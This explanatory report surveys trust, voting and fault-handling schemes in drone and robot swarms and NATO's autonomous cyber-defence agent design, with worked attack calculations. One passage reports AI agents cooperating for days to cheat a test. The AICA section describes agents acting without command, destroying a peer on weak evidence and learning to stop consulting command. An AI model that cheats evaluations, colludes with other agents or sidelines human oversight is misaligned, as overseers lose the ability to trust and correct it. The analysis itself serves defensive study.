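A drone with a bad record can leave and return under a new identity. Its score resets to 0.5 and rises to 0.75 after only two good acts. Partners can close this gap by also requiring a vacuity of no more than 0.1, which takes at least 18 observed acts to reach. This rule needs slower forgetting, because with a forgetting factor of 0.9 the evidence never exceeds ten acts and the vacuity never drops below about 0.17. It also keeps sound replacements waiting, which is a problem for a swarm that is losing drones quickly. Tying each record to a certificate or to a key derived from the drone's chip makes a new identity harder to obtain, but an authority then has to register every drone in advance.

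### When movement looks like misconduct

Drones in a swarm often see only that a message failed to arrive. In a grey hole attack, a compromised drone exploits this by offering to relay messages, so that routes form through it, and then dropping some of them. *An Investigation of Defence Protocols For the Mitigation of Grey Hole Attacks* (Hutchins, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, studies why uncompromised drones are so easily mistaken for attackers. Its main application is search and rescue, and Hutchins tested the methods in a network simulator.

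Many trust schemes rely on a watchdog. After passing a message to a relay, the sender listens for the relay to retransmit it. If the sender hears nothing, it records misbehaviour by the relay. But the relay may have flown out of the sender's radio range, or the next drone on the route may have moved away. Two drones flying in opposite directions at 25 metres per second move 100 metres farther apart in two seconds, which is enough to break a link near the limit of its range.

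A simple count of delivered and lost messages can give a sound relay and a grey hole nearly the same score. Suppose that a sound relay loses 5% of messages at short range and 40% near the limit of its range, and spends half its time at each, so it loses 22.5% overall. A grey hole that stays at short range and deliberately drops 20% of messages loses 24%, including ordinary losses. After many messages, their scores are about 0.77 and 0.76. An observer who separates the records by distance can tell them apart, because at short range the sound relay loses only 5% and the grey hole 24%.

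Hutchins does something similar with distance, speed and direction. His method scores each message according to how the drones were moving when it was sent, then combines this history with their present movement to predict whether the partner will forward the next message. A drone that is about to fly out of range is a poor relay whether or not it is compromised, so the sender can choose another route without treating it as hostile. Allowing for movement also makes some attacks harder to detect, because an attacker can drop messages mainly when his drone is moving fast or is far away.

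Hutchins distinguishes grey holes that drop messages at random, in certain periods, or according to which drone sent them. An attacker of the last kind could target a single partner. That partner would report the attacker, but the other drones would honestly rate it highly, and a rule designed to stop false accusations would reject the report.

Observing for longer makes a judgement more reliable, but the attack continues during that time, and averaging over a long period can hide a short attack. Hutchins therefore trained a classifier to decide as soon as it was confident enough. In one example, after seeing half of the recorded sequence, the classifier identified an attacker that dropped every message.

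The best defence also depends on the attack. Hutchins objects that researchers commonly test a defence against one attack and choose the protocol with the best average. He instead tests each defence against many attacks and measures its regret, which is how much worse it performs than the best defence available for each attack. He then favours the defence whose largest regret is smallest. In one comparison, the two methods selected different protocols. By his standard, SHIELD's weakest result among its six attacks would be more useful to a commander than its best one.

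Drones can also judge each message instead of its sender. Rudzītis and Chiumento give each drone a filter that learns from normal flights, without examples of attacks, how its partners' messages usually relate to place and time. The filter then estimates how far to trust each new message. They tested it on simulated drones keeping formation over unreliable links. Such a filter can discard one late position report and accept the next, so a brief fault need not damage the sender's reputation.

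### Finding an altered message by test routes

Losing a message is ambiguous, but a poor link hardly ever turns one well-formed message into another. Farina, Salvato and colleagues (2026), in *DRUID*, use this kind of evidence to find a compromised relay without keeping a score:

1. Drone A splits a message into several shares and sends each one to drone B by a separate route. Any two genuine shares are enough to rebuild the message, and one alone reveals nothing.

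2. B checks whether the shares agree and can tell which route delivered an altered one.

3. A sends further shares by routes that use only part of the suspect route. If a share arrives altered, the culprit is in that part. If it arrives intact, the culprit is in the rest.

4. A repeats this until one suspect remains. If no suitable test route exists, it moves some of the drones on the safe routes to create one.

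The tests look like ordinary traffic, so an attacker has little reason to pause the attack. In 178,731 simulated network layouts, DRUID identified the compromised drone 97% of the time, compared with 54% for an earlier method. By design, DRUID never flags an uncompromised drone. Moving the drones generally took a few seconds.

That guarantee depends on strict assumptions. Farina and colleagues allow only one compromised drone, and all the drones must hover in place except when the method moves them. The compromised drone must also alter messages, so a grey hole that only drops them would need a different test. A fast-moving attack swarm would meet few of these conditions, but a line of relay drones hovering behind the front might meet most of them. There, a falling trust score could trigger the test, and the test could show whether a drone was compromised before anyone revoked its credential.

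### Military use

Public accounts of military swarms give no clear example of reputation scoring in service. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the American research programme OFFSET, the British Army's test bed of eight aircraft, and products from Auterion, Anduril and Helsing. It mentions shared mission software, cooperation between different makers' aircraft and human oversight, but not drones scoring one another. This omission is weak evidence that scoring is not in use, because the survey focused on other safeguards and armed forces have good reason to hide how they detect a captured drone. The Army Research Laboratory's part in SHIELD shows military interest in the method, but not that it is close to being fielded.

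Present conditions would also limit the usefulness of reputation scores. In a group of three drones, only two can observe the third, so a single insider could make up half of its observers. An attack drone that flies for 15 minutes, mostly in radio silence, may never give its partners 18 acts to observe. The method better suits larger groups that fly for hours and communicate often, such as relay and surveillance drones.

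## Robot swarms that vote members out

With trust scores, each drone decides for itself which partners to ignore, so half a swarm may keep using data the other half rejects. A vote gives the whole swarm one answer. IRIDIA, a robotics laboratory at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, has tested two ways for a swarm to shut out bad members without a commander. In the first, robots pay to send a report and lose the payment if the report looks wrong. In the second, they vote on which members to expel. Both experiments were civilian and used small wheeled robots, some real and some simulated.

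The robots move over a floor of black and white tiles, of which 25% are white, and the swarm has to estimate that share. Each robot wanders at random, checks the colour beneath it once a second and reports the share of white it has seen so far. A Byzantine robot reports a false figure. One robot could do the job alone, but if it were faulty, there would be no others to correct its estimate.

### A ledger that every robot keeps

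The swarm has no central computer, so the robots keep their records on a blockchain. In *Blockchain technology for mobile multi-robot systems*, Dorigo, Pacheco and colleagues (2024) describe a blockchain as an unchangeable digital ledger that a network of equals maintains without a central authority. Each robot holds a full copy, and two robots exchange new entries when they come within about 10 cm of each other.

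The entries are grouped into blocks, which are added at least 15 seconds apart. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so altering an old entry would invalidate every later block. Only authorised robots may add blocks. If there are 12 of them, each may sign only one of any seven consecutive blocks, so a minority cannot write the record by itself. The ledger also holds a program, called a smart contract, that applies the swarm's rules. Every robot runs it on the same entries and gets the same result.

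### Paying to report

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) make each robot stake 40 tokens on every report. Once the program has collected as many reports as there are robots, it discards those more than 20 percentage points from the current estimate and averages the rest. Robots with accepted reports get their tokens back and share the stakes of the others. If the program rejects three reports out of 16, the other 13 robots divide 120 tokens and gain about nine each.

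Every robot also receives a basic income of 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The gaps between payments keep doubling, so a robot whose reports always fail soon runs short of tokens to send more. In simulated swarms of 24, the six robots that always reported 0% white sent about five reports each in the first hour and about two each over the next nine hours.

The method worked on real robots in tests by Strobel and colleagues, who made five runs for each setting. When nine of the 24 robots always reported 0%, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, whereas a plain average would have been about nine points too low. With no bad robots the error was 0.6 points, so the defence barely reduced accuracy. The false reports were easy to spot but realistic, since a robot whose wheels spin on a black tile also reports 0%.

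In one simulated run, two of the 18 sound robots sent poor estimates early on, before they had seen much of the floor. The program rejected those estimates, and the two robots earned much less than the others for the rest of the run. They stayed in the swarm but had less influence on its answer.

### Two ways past the filter

A closed swarm cannot replace lost robots or grow to suit a larger job. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, found that 12 properly working robots struggled to measure a larger floor, and that expanding the swarm to 30 brought the error close to zero. Opening the swarm also lets attackers in, and the token method then failed in two ways. Zakir and colleagues tested it with a maximum distance of 0.10 from the current estimate, half the limit in the 2023 paper.

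The first failure came from robots that reported 0.09 below the current estimate. The limit is public, because the program is on the ledger, so an attacker can stay just inside it, keep its tokens and pull the estimate down. A short calculation shows how far. Let *b* be the share of reports that come from attackers and *h* the average report of the sound robots. The estimate *m* stops moving when

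*m* = *b*(*m* − 0.09) + (1 − *b*)*h*,

which gives

*m* = *h* − 0.09*b* / (1 − *b*).

If a third of the reports come from attackers, the swarm settles at 20.5% white instead of 25%, and if half do, at 16%. Once attackers send more than about 53% of the reports, the gap exceeds 0.10 and the filter starts to reject the sound robots' reports. Without those reports, the estimate falls by nine points a round until it reaches zero. An open swarm that keeps admitting attackers will eventually pass that threshold.

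Strobel and colleagues had foreseen this attack and expected it to do little harm as long as attackers were a minority. They suggested that robots first publish only a digital fingerprint of each report, then reveal the figure after every robot has committed. This would stop an attacker from copying other reports in the same round, but the attacker could still aim 0.09 below the last published estimate.

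The second failure occurred in a swarm of eight robots, four of them Byzantine from the start. The first round has no earlier estimate to compare reports with, so the program averages them all. Four reports of 25% and four of 0% give 12.5%, and sound robots that have not yet found the white areas can easily pull the average below 10%. From then on, the filter accepts 0% and rejects the correct answer. The program also rejects reports from sound robots that join later and gives their stakes to the attackers, so these robots cannot correct the estimate. With the original limit of 0.20, both sides' reports would probably have passed, leaving the estimate at about half the true value.

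### Voting with lists of suspects

In Zakir and colleagues' own method, the program on the ledger only counts votes, and each robot decides whom to suspect. The robots could therefore use different tests and keep them secret, which would deprive attackers of a public limit to aim at. In the experiments, however, all the sound robots used the same test. A removal goes like this:

1. About every eight minutes, each robot examines the others' recent reports. If three or more are nearly identical, it suspects those robots of collusion. Otherwise it suspects any robot whose report is unusually far from the average, given how much the reports vary.

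2. A robot that suspects somebody proposes a vote. The vote opens when half the swarm, and at least five robots, have proposed one.

3. Each robot with voting rights submits a list of all its suspects. Voting lasts for five blocks, which takes at least 75 seconds.

4. The program removes every robot that appears on at least half of the lists and on no fewer than five. The other robots then ignore it, and those that voted against it divide its tokens.

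The attackers also vote, and they accuse the uncompromised robots whose reports are closest to the average. When an accusation succeeds, they receive the same reward as any other robot.

The founding members may vote from the start. A newcomer first has to contribute a set number of valid reports, either one or ten in the experiments. The swarm also admits a limited number of newcomers for each robot it removes, to stop an attacker from flooding it with new identities.

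### How two mistakes can expel a sound robot

Suppose a swarm has 12 voting members, four of them colluding, and all 12 submit lists. Removing a member takes six votes. The four colluders agree to name D, a sound robot whose reports have been accurate. If two of the other seven sound robots also name D by mistake, the program removes it.

If each of those seven has a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting D, independently of the others, the chance of at least two mistakes is 4.4%. If the error rate is 20%, the chance is 42%. Without the colluders, at least six of the seven would have to be wrong, which would happen about once in ten million votes at a 5% error rate.

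The mistakes are unlikely to be independent. In Zakir and colleagues' experiments, the sound robots all apply the same test to the same reports, so a report that looks suspicious to one will probably look suspicious to most. The two Patriot crews that mistook the same jet for a missile had the same problem. A swarm whose members used different tests would share fewer mistakes, but two separate mistakes would still be enough to expel D.

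A higher threshold would protect D and the colluders alike:

| Share of lists needed | Votes needed | Mistakes that expel a sound robot | Sound robots that must name a colluder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 6 | 2 | 6 of 8 |
| Two thirds | 8 | 4 | All 8 |

Each wrongful removal can make the next one easier. Suppose the swarm expels D and admits three newcomers, two of them attackers. If the newcomers can vote almost at once, six of the 14 voters are attackers, and one mistake is enough to reach the seven votes needed. If the newcomers have to wait, four of the 11 voters are attackers, and the next expulsion again takes two mistakes.

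### What the waiting period changed

Zakir and colleagues tested both waiting periods in three simulated experiments. Each began with 12 robots, lasted an hour and was run ten times per setting. Crude attackers always reported 0%, while subtle ones reported 0.09 below the estimate, with a little noise added so that their figures differed. True removals are the share of attackers that the swarm had removed by the end, and false removals are the share of sound robots it had removed.

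| Experiment | True removals | False removals |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Attackers already inside.** Four of the first 12 are attackers. Three robots join for each removal, each with an even chance of being an attacker. | Crude attackers: about the same for both waits. Subtle attackers: much higher with the ten-report wait. | Lower with the ten-report wait. Subtle attackers raise the rate for both waits. |
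| **2. Takeover.** The first 12 are sound. Attackers join after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and two more join for each removal. | Higher with the ten-report wait. | Lower with the ten-report wait, and high throughout with the one-report wait. |
| **3. Growth.** The first 12 are sound. Robots join at the same times, and two more join for each removal, each with an even chance of being an attacker. | Similar to experiment 1. The one-report wait does worse, especially against subtle attackers. | Lower with the ten-report wait, but higher than in experiment 1. |

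The ten-report wait was at least as good as the one-report wait on both measures throughout, and it mattered most in the attempted takeover. With the one-report wait, newcomers soon voted out the founders. Only founders could add blocks to the ledger, so the ledger stalled and the remaining sound robots could no longer expel other robots. Attackers then made up as much as 100% of the swarm. With the ten-report wait, their share still reached 80%, but it fell below a third in the last 15 minutes.

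That recovery came under favourable conditions, because Zakir and colleagues added no new attackers in the last 15 minutes so that they could measure removal on its own. A real enemy would not pause like this. Until then, however, the test had been harsher than a real operation, because it added two attackers after each removal, and no sensible commander would replace every expelled drone with two unchecked ones.

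In the first experiment, subtle attackers still made up about a third of the swarm, and the estimate stayed within five points of the truth under both waiting periods. This fits the calculation above, which gives an error of 4.5 points. In the growth experiment, the swarm nearly tripled and then shrank. With the longer wait, it ended at almost twice its original size, with hardly any subtle attackers left. It had also expelled many sound robots, partly because of the test for collusion. Sound robots' reports become more alike as the swarm approaches the right answer, and the test can wrongly flag this similarity as collusion.

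Zakir and colleagues repeated the takeover experiment with real robots, starting with eight on a one-square-metre floor and allowing up to 24. They ran each combination of attacker and waiting period once, for four runs in total. The number of robots fell much as it did in matching simulations. The runs show that the voting works on real hardware, but they are too few to show how often it expels the wrong robot.

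The waiting period helps only if the swarm can identify newcomers as attackers before they qualify. It gives no protection against an insider that behaves well until it can vote, or against a compromised founder. The subtle attackers were designed to beat the token method's fixed limit. Attackers that spread their reports more widely to avoid the collusion test would have challenged the voting method more.

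### Why one third matters

In 1982 the computer scientists Lamport, Shostak and Pease published the proof behind the puzzle of the Byzantine generals. If members exchange unsigned messages, the sound ones can be sure of reaching agreement only if they make up more than two thirds of the group. With *n* members and *f* traitors,

*n* > 3*f*.

For example, in a swarm of three drones with one traitor, drone A has to tell B and C whether to attack or retreat. B receives the order to attack, but C reports that A ordered a retreat. B cannot tell whether A gave them different orders or C is lying. With a fourth drone and still only one traitor, B can compare three versions of the order and follow the majority.

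A swarm of 12 can therefore tolerate three traitors. With four, exactly two thirds are sound, which is just too few.

The proof assumes that membership is fixed and known, that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows its immediate sender, and that a member can tell when an expected message is missing. If members sign their messages, C cannot forge an order from A, and the sound members can agree however many traitors there are, as long as messages arrive on time. If there is no limit on how late messages can be, the one-third bound applies even with signatures, because the others cannot tell whether a silent member is a traitor or only cut off.

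The IRIDIA ledger uses signatures, and according to Strobel and colleagues, an attacker would need more than half the robots to control what it records. The ledger protects the record of the votes but does not make the votes correct. Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write in *Swarm Oracle* that the earlier experiments with floor tiles gave no formal guarantee against attack, and that a small coordinated group could exploit the token system to gain voting power.

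Their own method builds in the one-third limit. Twelve real robots use cameras to agree on the colour of a landmark, and each stakes some of its reputation tokens on its report. The swarm decides only when reports carrying two thirds of the possible stakes have arrived, and the majority of those stakes wins. If attackers hold less than a third of the tokens, the other robots can reach two thirds without them, so the attackers cannot block a decision by staying silent. They also cannot win a vote, because a majority of two thirds is more than one third. In trials with up to four attackers, the swarm rejected every proposal that began with an attacker's false observation.

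Drones can also agree on something false. If nine sound drones all mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, their agreement is still consistent with the proof, which guarantees only that they will agree.

### What changes in war

**Broken communication** can affect a vote. The rule compares accusations with the number of lists submitted, so an enemy gains by silencing voters. In the swarm of 12 with four colluders, the enemy could jam four of the sound robots during a vote. Only eight lists would arrive, the minimum of five votes would apply, and the colluders would need just one mistaken accusation from a sound robot to expel another. Splitting the swarm in half would block every expulsion, as with a revocation ledger, because it takes at least seven of the 12 founders to keep adding blocks.

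The laboratory swarms coped with poor links. In Strobel and colleagues' sparsest test, a robot was in contact with 0.24 others on average, and the swarm still reached an accurate answer, though more slowly. But those robots were wandering inside a walled arena, so they eventually met again. Two halves of a swarm separated by a jammer may not regain contact. In Pacheco and colleagues' system, robots that stop reporting also lose tokens, which lets the swarm keep making decisions but would penalise a properly working drone for being jammed.

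The voting is slow even when the links work. An insider could act for eight minutes before the next check and for more than a minute longer while the votes came in. An attack drone with 15 minutes of flying time might complete its mission first. A partner that ignored suspicious messages without waiting for the vote would limit the damage.

Combat losses raise the proportion of insiders, because an enemy who knows which drones are his will try not to shoot them down. A swarm of 12 with three insiders is within the one-third limit. If it loses three sound drones, it has three insiders among nine and is no longer safe. If it loses six of its 12 founders, the ledger stops, even with 20 replacements in the air. The swarm could authorise some replacements to add blocks before then, but it would have to trust them sooner than is ideal. A long waiting period for voting rights causes a similar problem.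 If only four sound drones have those rights, they cannot cast the five votes needed to expel an insider.

Strobel and colleagues point out that any surviving robot carries the complete record, which is an advantage when many are lost. In war, the enemy could also recover that record from a single captured drone.

**Identical members** make the one-third limit less reliable. It works if members fail or fall to the enemy one at a time, but weapons of one type can fail together, as Scharre warned. A single flaw in shared software could turn all 12 members into insiders at once. Pacheco and colleagues want swarms to combine robots from several owners, to guard against a bias in any one owner's design. Mixing suppliers could protect a coalition swarm in the same way, but only if each supplier provides less than a third of the drones. With four drones from each of three suppliers, a flaw in one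 supplier's drones would compromise exactly a third of the swarm, which is too many. With three drones from each of four suppliers, it would compromise a quarter, which is within the limit, as long as the suppliers did not share the faulty component.

A shared flaw can also make a swarm vote against the one member without it. Suppose 11 drones have a recognition program that overlooks vehicles under a new type of camouflage, and the twelfth has a better one. When the twelfth reports tanks in a valley that looks empty to the others, it looks like the outlier. The robots on the tiled floor were all measuring the same quantity, so a report far from the average was probably wrong, but a scout is most useful when it reports something the others have missed.

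Expulsion was also final in Zakir and colleagues' experiments, so a sound robot expelled by mistake could not return after an inspection. They suggest that people could set the voting thresholds in advance and keep the power to pause or review a removal. A person could save the twelfth drone by looking at its pictures before the others cut it off, but that requires a working link to that person during the vote.

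## Software agents that defend military networks

A drone or vehicle usually carries several computers, and an enemy who gets malicious software (malware) into one of them may gain an insider without touching the machine. Between 2016 and 2019, a NATO research group called IST-152, with scientists from 11 countries, designed a software agent to fight malware from inside the machine. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) describes the design. The design is based on reasoning, invented scenarios and a few partial prototypes, so it shows what military researchers thought such an agent would need but not how well one would work.

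### Why the agent has to act alone

The design assumes malware has already got in. In one example, infected maintenance equipment passes malware to the computer that steers a vehicle. The malware then searches the vehicle's internal network for the battle management system, which holds its orders and the positions of other forces, and later tries to enter the radio.

In an office network, sensors would send data to a central site, where analysts would find the malware and remove it remotely. In combat, this may fail because the enemy is jamming the link or the unit is keeping radio silence. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, adds that sophisticated malware may begin by cutting or forging the link to the monitoring centre. Any crew probably has neither the skill nor the time to help, and an attacker who seizes the controls of a moving vehicle can crash it before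 a remote team responds.

The agent has five main functions:

1. It collects data about the computer and about itself, and works out whether something is wrong.
2. It draws up possible responses, predicts their effects and chooses the one that best fits its goals.
3. It consults other agents, the command system or a person when it cannot solve the problem alone.
4. It carries out the plan, checks the effects and adjusts.
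5. It learns from the results.

In an example from Kott and colleagues, a vehicle is in combat when a system file changes and the radio makes an unfamiliar transmission. The agent could do nothing, shut down the radio or shut down the whole computer, but it predicts that shutting down the radio may make a weapon malfunction. Restoring the changed file from a backup may be a better choice in combat. In a parked vehicle, the agent could instead plant a fake password file to identify the attacker.

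Any of these actions could break something the crew needs. Kott and colleagues accept that risk and argue that commanders must weigh it against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

### How the agents are meant to cooperate

Each agent must be able to defend its own computer alone. Malware will try to find and destroy the agent, and messages help reveal its location, so it contacts others only when it needs more information or computing power. Two agents first authenticate each other and list the services and spare capacity they can offer. One then proposes a joint action, and the other accepts, refuses or suggests something else.

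If agent A finds that a service on its computer is producing malicious traffic, it can warn agent B, which runs the same service. B can stop the service at once, finish its current task first, ask A to take over some of its work in return, or ignore the warning. This freedom gives B some protection if A is an insider trying to make it shut down a useful service, but it also lets B ignore a genuine warning.

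An agent can also ask the command system whether to delete a suspicious program. If an authenticated answer arrives, the agent checks that it can carry out the order, then does so and reports the result. If no answer arrives, the agent decides for itself. An enemy can therefore keep people out of the decision just by blocking the reply.

### How the command system checks an agent

Kott and colleagues require that, whenever asked, an agent give a controller data for judging its trustworthiness. They do not specify what the data are, how often the controller should ask, or what it should conclude if the agent does not reply. An agent may be silent because it is hiding, cut off or destroyed, so silence is as ambiguous as a missing IFF reply.

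They also propose keeping keys in protected hardware and attesting the agent's software, but acknowledge that a way to check an agent while it runs still has to be developed.

Learning makes this harder because an agent that learns during a mission no longer matches the version its commanders approved. *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (Théron and Kott, 2019) even calls for agents to adapt their own code. Attestation that covered everything that changed would flag every agent that had learned something, but leaving out the learned part would let the enemy tamper with it undetected. One option in the NATO design avoids the problem by letting the agent record what it sees without changing its behaviour during the mission. The agent would adapt more slowly, but the command system could still compare it with the approved version.

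An agent's behavior can also drift without enemy involvement. An appendix to the design by De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott warns that an agent might stop sending requests to command after learning that they usually go unanswered.

### How agents judge one another

The design lets an agent judge a partner by its keys, certificates and attestation, and by a reputation score based on observed behaviour. Kott and colleagues also want agents to detect fake identities, attest whole groups of devices at once over broken networks, and analyse their neighbours' activity when they have no link to command. They give no formula for the score and no threshold for distrust. They also don't say which evidence should prevail when a partner has valid keys but behaves badly, as an insider does.

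Théron and Kott list "Friend or foe?" as one of twelve research challenges and acknowledge that the protocols for judging an unknown agent still need to be specified and evaluated.

Agents are supposed to share only the information that a joint task requires, to limit what an insider can learn. This protection is weaker in the appendix's scenario, where the command system keeps changing its network address to hide from malware, but every agent knows the rule for working out the next address. An enemy that captured one agent could learn the rule.

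### Twenty-eight seconds without command

In the main design, agents that find a compromised computer open a hidden channel among themselves. They warn one another not to trust the computer's data or send it anything sensitive, agree on a plan to recover it, and check their own systems.

In a scenario by De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, an agent called Blue-17 guards a device that malware has just entered, and two friendly agents, Blue-19 and Blue-23, guard devices nearby. The times in the scenario are only illustrative.

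| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity on its device |
| 0.22 | It asks the command system for instructions |
| 3 | With no answer, it asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 10 | It stops waiting for them |
| 12 | It diverts the malware into a decoy, because it is not confident in its own detection |
| 23 | A reply arrives from Blue-23, but the signature is invalid |
| 28 | It quarantines or destroys Blue-23 |
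| 28.3 | It replaces Blue-23 with a copy of itself |

The invalid signature is weak evidence against Blue-23, because malware that controlled Blue-23 and its key could have signed the reply correctly. An invalid signature suggests instead that the message was damaged in transit or that somebody without the key sent it in Blue-23's name. If agents erased any agent whose reply had an invalid signature, an enemy could get uncompromised agents erased by forging replies from them. Blue-17 could have asked for a second reply or an attestation first. It was more careful with the suspected malware, which it put in a decoy for observation.

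Blue-17 may also be the wrong agent to copy, because malware had been on its device for about 28 seconds. De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott want the agent to run outside the device's operating system, behind a hardware barrier, so malware cannot reach it. If that barrier failed, the rescue function would carry the infection to a healthy device. If a compromised agent could replace one neighbour every 28 seconds, and each copy did the same, there would be more than 1,000 compromised agents in less than five minutes.

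The scenario also conflicts with the main design, which allows an agent to take destructive action only on its own computer. Kott and colleagues do not explain the exception. They give no rule for cases where two agents accuse each other, and no way for a wrongly accused agent to clear itself.

### Rescue, fail-safe and self-removal

The documents propose several ways to recover or stop an agent, but most are only a sentence or two long.

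| Function | What the authors propose | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A sound agent overwrites a compromised one with a fresh copy | Who may order it, and how to check that the copy is clean |
| Remote control | A controller can observe, direct, change and update the agent, with a clear procedure for handing over control | The procedure itself |
| Fail-safe mode | In exceptional cases the agent contacts a person or enters a fail-safe mode | What triggers the mode, and what the agent does in it |
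| Self-removal | The agent deletes itself if it finds that it is outside its intended network, or as a last resort for safety | How to make a hijacked agent obey |
| Limits on copying | A certain number of devices must agree before an agent moves to a new one | How many, and what to do if they are out of contact |
| Separation from weapons | Lethal systems are physically separate, so that a rogue agent cannot reach them | How a person would control them if the link failed |

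The handover procedure, fail-safe mode and last-resort self-destruction come from Kott. The rest comes from the NATO design, which lists the fail-safe process only as a research challenge. The self-removal rule helps against an agent that has spread too far, but not against one that is in the right place and working for the enemy. To stop the second kind of agent, the command system would need to revoke its keys. The section on key management covers how to create and distribute keys, but not how to revoke them.

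### How software differs from a drone

An enemy who copies a software agent and its keys can run the copy under the same identity while the original keeps working. A captured drone, by contrast, is in only one place, and its owner may notice that it is missing. Protected hardware makes the keys harder to copy, but malware on the device might still use the hardware to sign its own messages.

Changes to software are also harder to see than a drone leaving its route, because an agent has to read its computer's state through functions that malware may intercept. In a second version of the vehicle example, the agent detects the malware trying to enter the radio but not that it succeeded. Any warning the agent sent by radio would then pass through equipment the enemy controlled.

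Replacing software takes little effort, however, which lowers the threshold for acting on suspicion. If leaving a hijacked agent in place would do 99 times as much harm as needlessly replacing a sound one, replacement makes sense once the probability of compromise exceeds 1%. That ratio may hold in a depot, but in combat, restarting the computer that runs a radio or a weapon could get people killed, so the threshold should be higher.

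A fresh copy also has whatever weakness let the malware in, so the same attack may succeed again. Many agents built alike can also go wrong together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises how METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found OpenAI agents cooperating for days to cheat a test. An appendix to the NATO design suggests running three implementations of an agent and letting the majority choose the next action. As with the voting robots, this helps only if the implementations do not share a flaw.

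### What researchers have built and tested

Kott and colleagues describe two partial prototypes. AHEAD places decoy services beside a computer's real ones to detect attackers and slow them down. The decoys were prototypes, but the software to control them was still in development. The second system deceives attackers through their own malware. Its one working plan sets up a fake file server and lets the malware steal the passwords for it. Neither prototype included cooperation between agents, and the descriptions give no success rates.

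The group's roadmap had three phases that would take eight or nine years in total, and it left cooperation and trustworthiness to the last phase. Théron and Kott expected daily military use to be at least 10 to 15 years away, or 2029 to 2034 at the earliest.

Much of the later testing uses the CAGE challenges, a series of simulated networks in which software agents defend computers against automated attackers. The third challenge involved a network of constantly moving drones, and the fourth gave each zone of a network its own defending agent, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025).

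CAGE 4 resembles the situation that the NATO group had in mind. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), which uses language models as the defenders, describes its setup as a headquarters, two deployed networks and a contractor's network where the attacker starts. During missions, some operational zones lose contact with the rest. Users occasionally let the attacker in by falling for a fake email. The defenders lose points when users cannot work, so they cannot do well by shutting everything down.

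CAGE 2, which has a single defender, also penalizes restoring a computer, and *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) explains that no other defensive action carries a penalty. This gives an agent trained there a reason not to restore computers on every slight suspicion, but its caution will suit a real vehicle only if the penalty reflects the harm an interruption would do.

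Commanders may want to change a cyber defense agent's priorities between missions. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) tests ways to steer an agent towards keeping data secret, keeping it accurate or keeping services running. Some of the methods adjust the agent's choices after training, so a commander might not have to train a new agent for each mission. The basic test used a simulated network of 16 computers and 100 runs of 200 steps each. It measured how often the agent chose the best action for the stated priority, not whether an enemy had altered the agent.

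The nearest system in real use is Google DeepMind's CodeMender, cited in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. It is a group of agents that repairs security flaws in software. The NATO group expressly distinguished its agent from tools that find and fix flaws, because its agent has to fight malware that is already inside the system it defends, often without outside help.

CAGE 4 comes closer to that task, although researchers are still examining what its results mean, as in the audit *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026). The simulated attacker breaks into computers but does not take over the defending agents, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent could recognise a hijacked partner. If the attacker could take over a defender, researchers could use the same simulation to count how often the other defenders replaced the hijacked agent and how often they erased a sound one.

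## Correcting or overriding a faulty member

A drone with a worn motor can still carry a camera, so expelling or quarantining it may waste a useful machine. The group can instead reduce the drone's influence on its partners, as the Trust-R method does, or fit it with a safety device that blocks dangerous commands. Fighter jets have carried such a device since 2014. The evidence for both approaches in drone swarms comes from simulation.

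### Giving a faulty neighbour less weight

Drones can stay in formation by repeatedly averaging their velocities. Pang and Liu (2020), in *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, start from this rule, in which *u*ᵢ is the velocity of drone *i* and *N* is the number of neighbours within radio range:

*u*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = [*u*ᵢ(*t*) + Σ *u*ⱼ(*t*)] / (*N* + 1).

The sum runs over the neighbours. If one of them flies slowly or veers to the side, the others copy part of its error. Trust-R replaces the equal shares with weights:

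*u*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*t*) + Σ *w*ⱼ*u*ⱼ(*t*).

A drone calculates the weights in three steps:

1. It looks up the trust level *g* of each drone. Pang and Liu (2020), in *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response*, a related paper, recommend 1 for a trusted drone, 0.5 for a faulty one and 0 for a failed one.

2. It rates its link to each neighbour as *f* = ½(*g*ᵢ + *g*ⱼ)η. The factor η is 1 between two trusted drones and 0.4 between a trusted drone and a failed one. The rating falls with distance and reaches zero at the limit of radio range.

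3. It divides each rating by the sum of all the ratings, counting its own trust level as the rating for itself, so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose six drones fly close together and one has failed. Under the old rule, each sound drone gives the failed one a weight of 1/6, or 17%. With the recommended settings, the failed drone's rating is 0.2 and the other five count as 1 each, so the failed drone's weight is 0.2/5.2, or 3.8%. A drone that is faulty but has not failed still gets 13%, so the settings do little about partial faults.

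Even with a small weight, a failed drone that never changes its velocity gradually pulls the sound drones towards that velocity if nothing else steers the group. They drift halfway there in about four updates under the old rule and about 18 under the new one. In Trust-R, leader drones also receive the destination from a base station and keep correcting their course towards it, and the lower weight gives those corrections time to work.

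The failed drone may be unable to keep up with the group. If it can manage only 2 metres per second while the others fly at 5, then in two and a half seconds it falls another 7.5 metres behind, the full radio range in the related paper's simulation. Pang and Liu accept that the swarm may abandon a drone with a severe fault.

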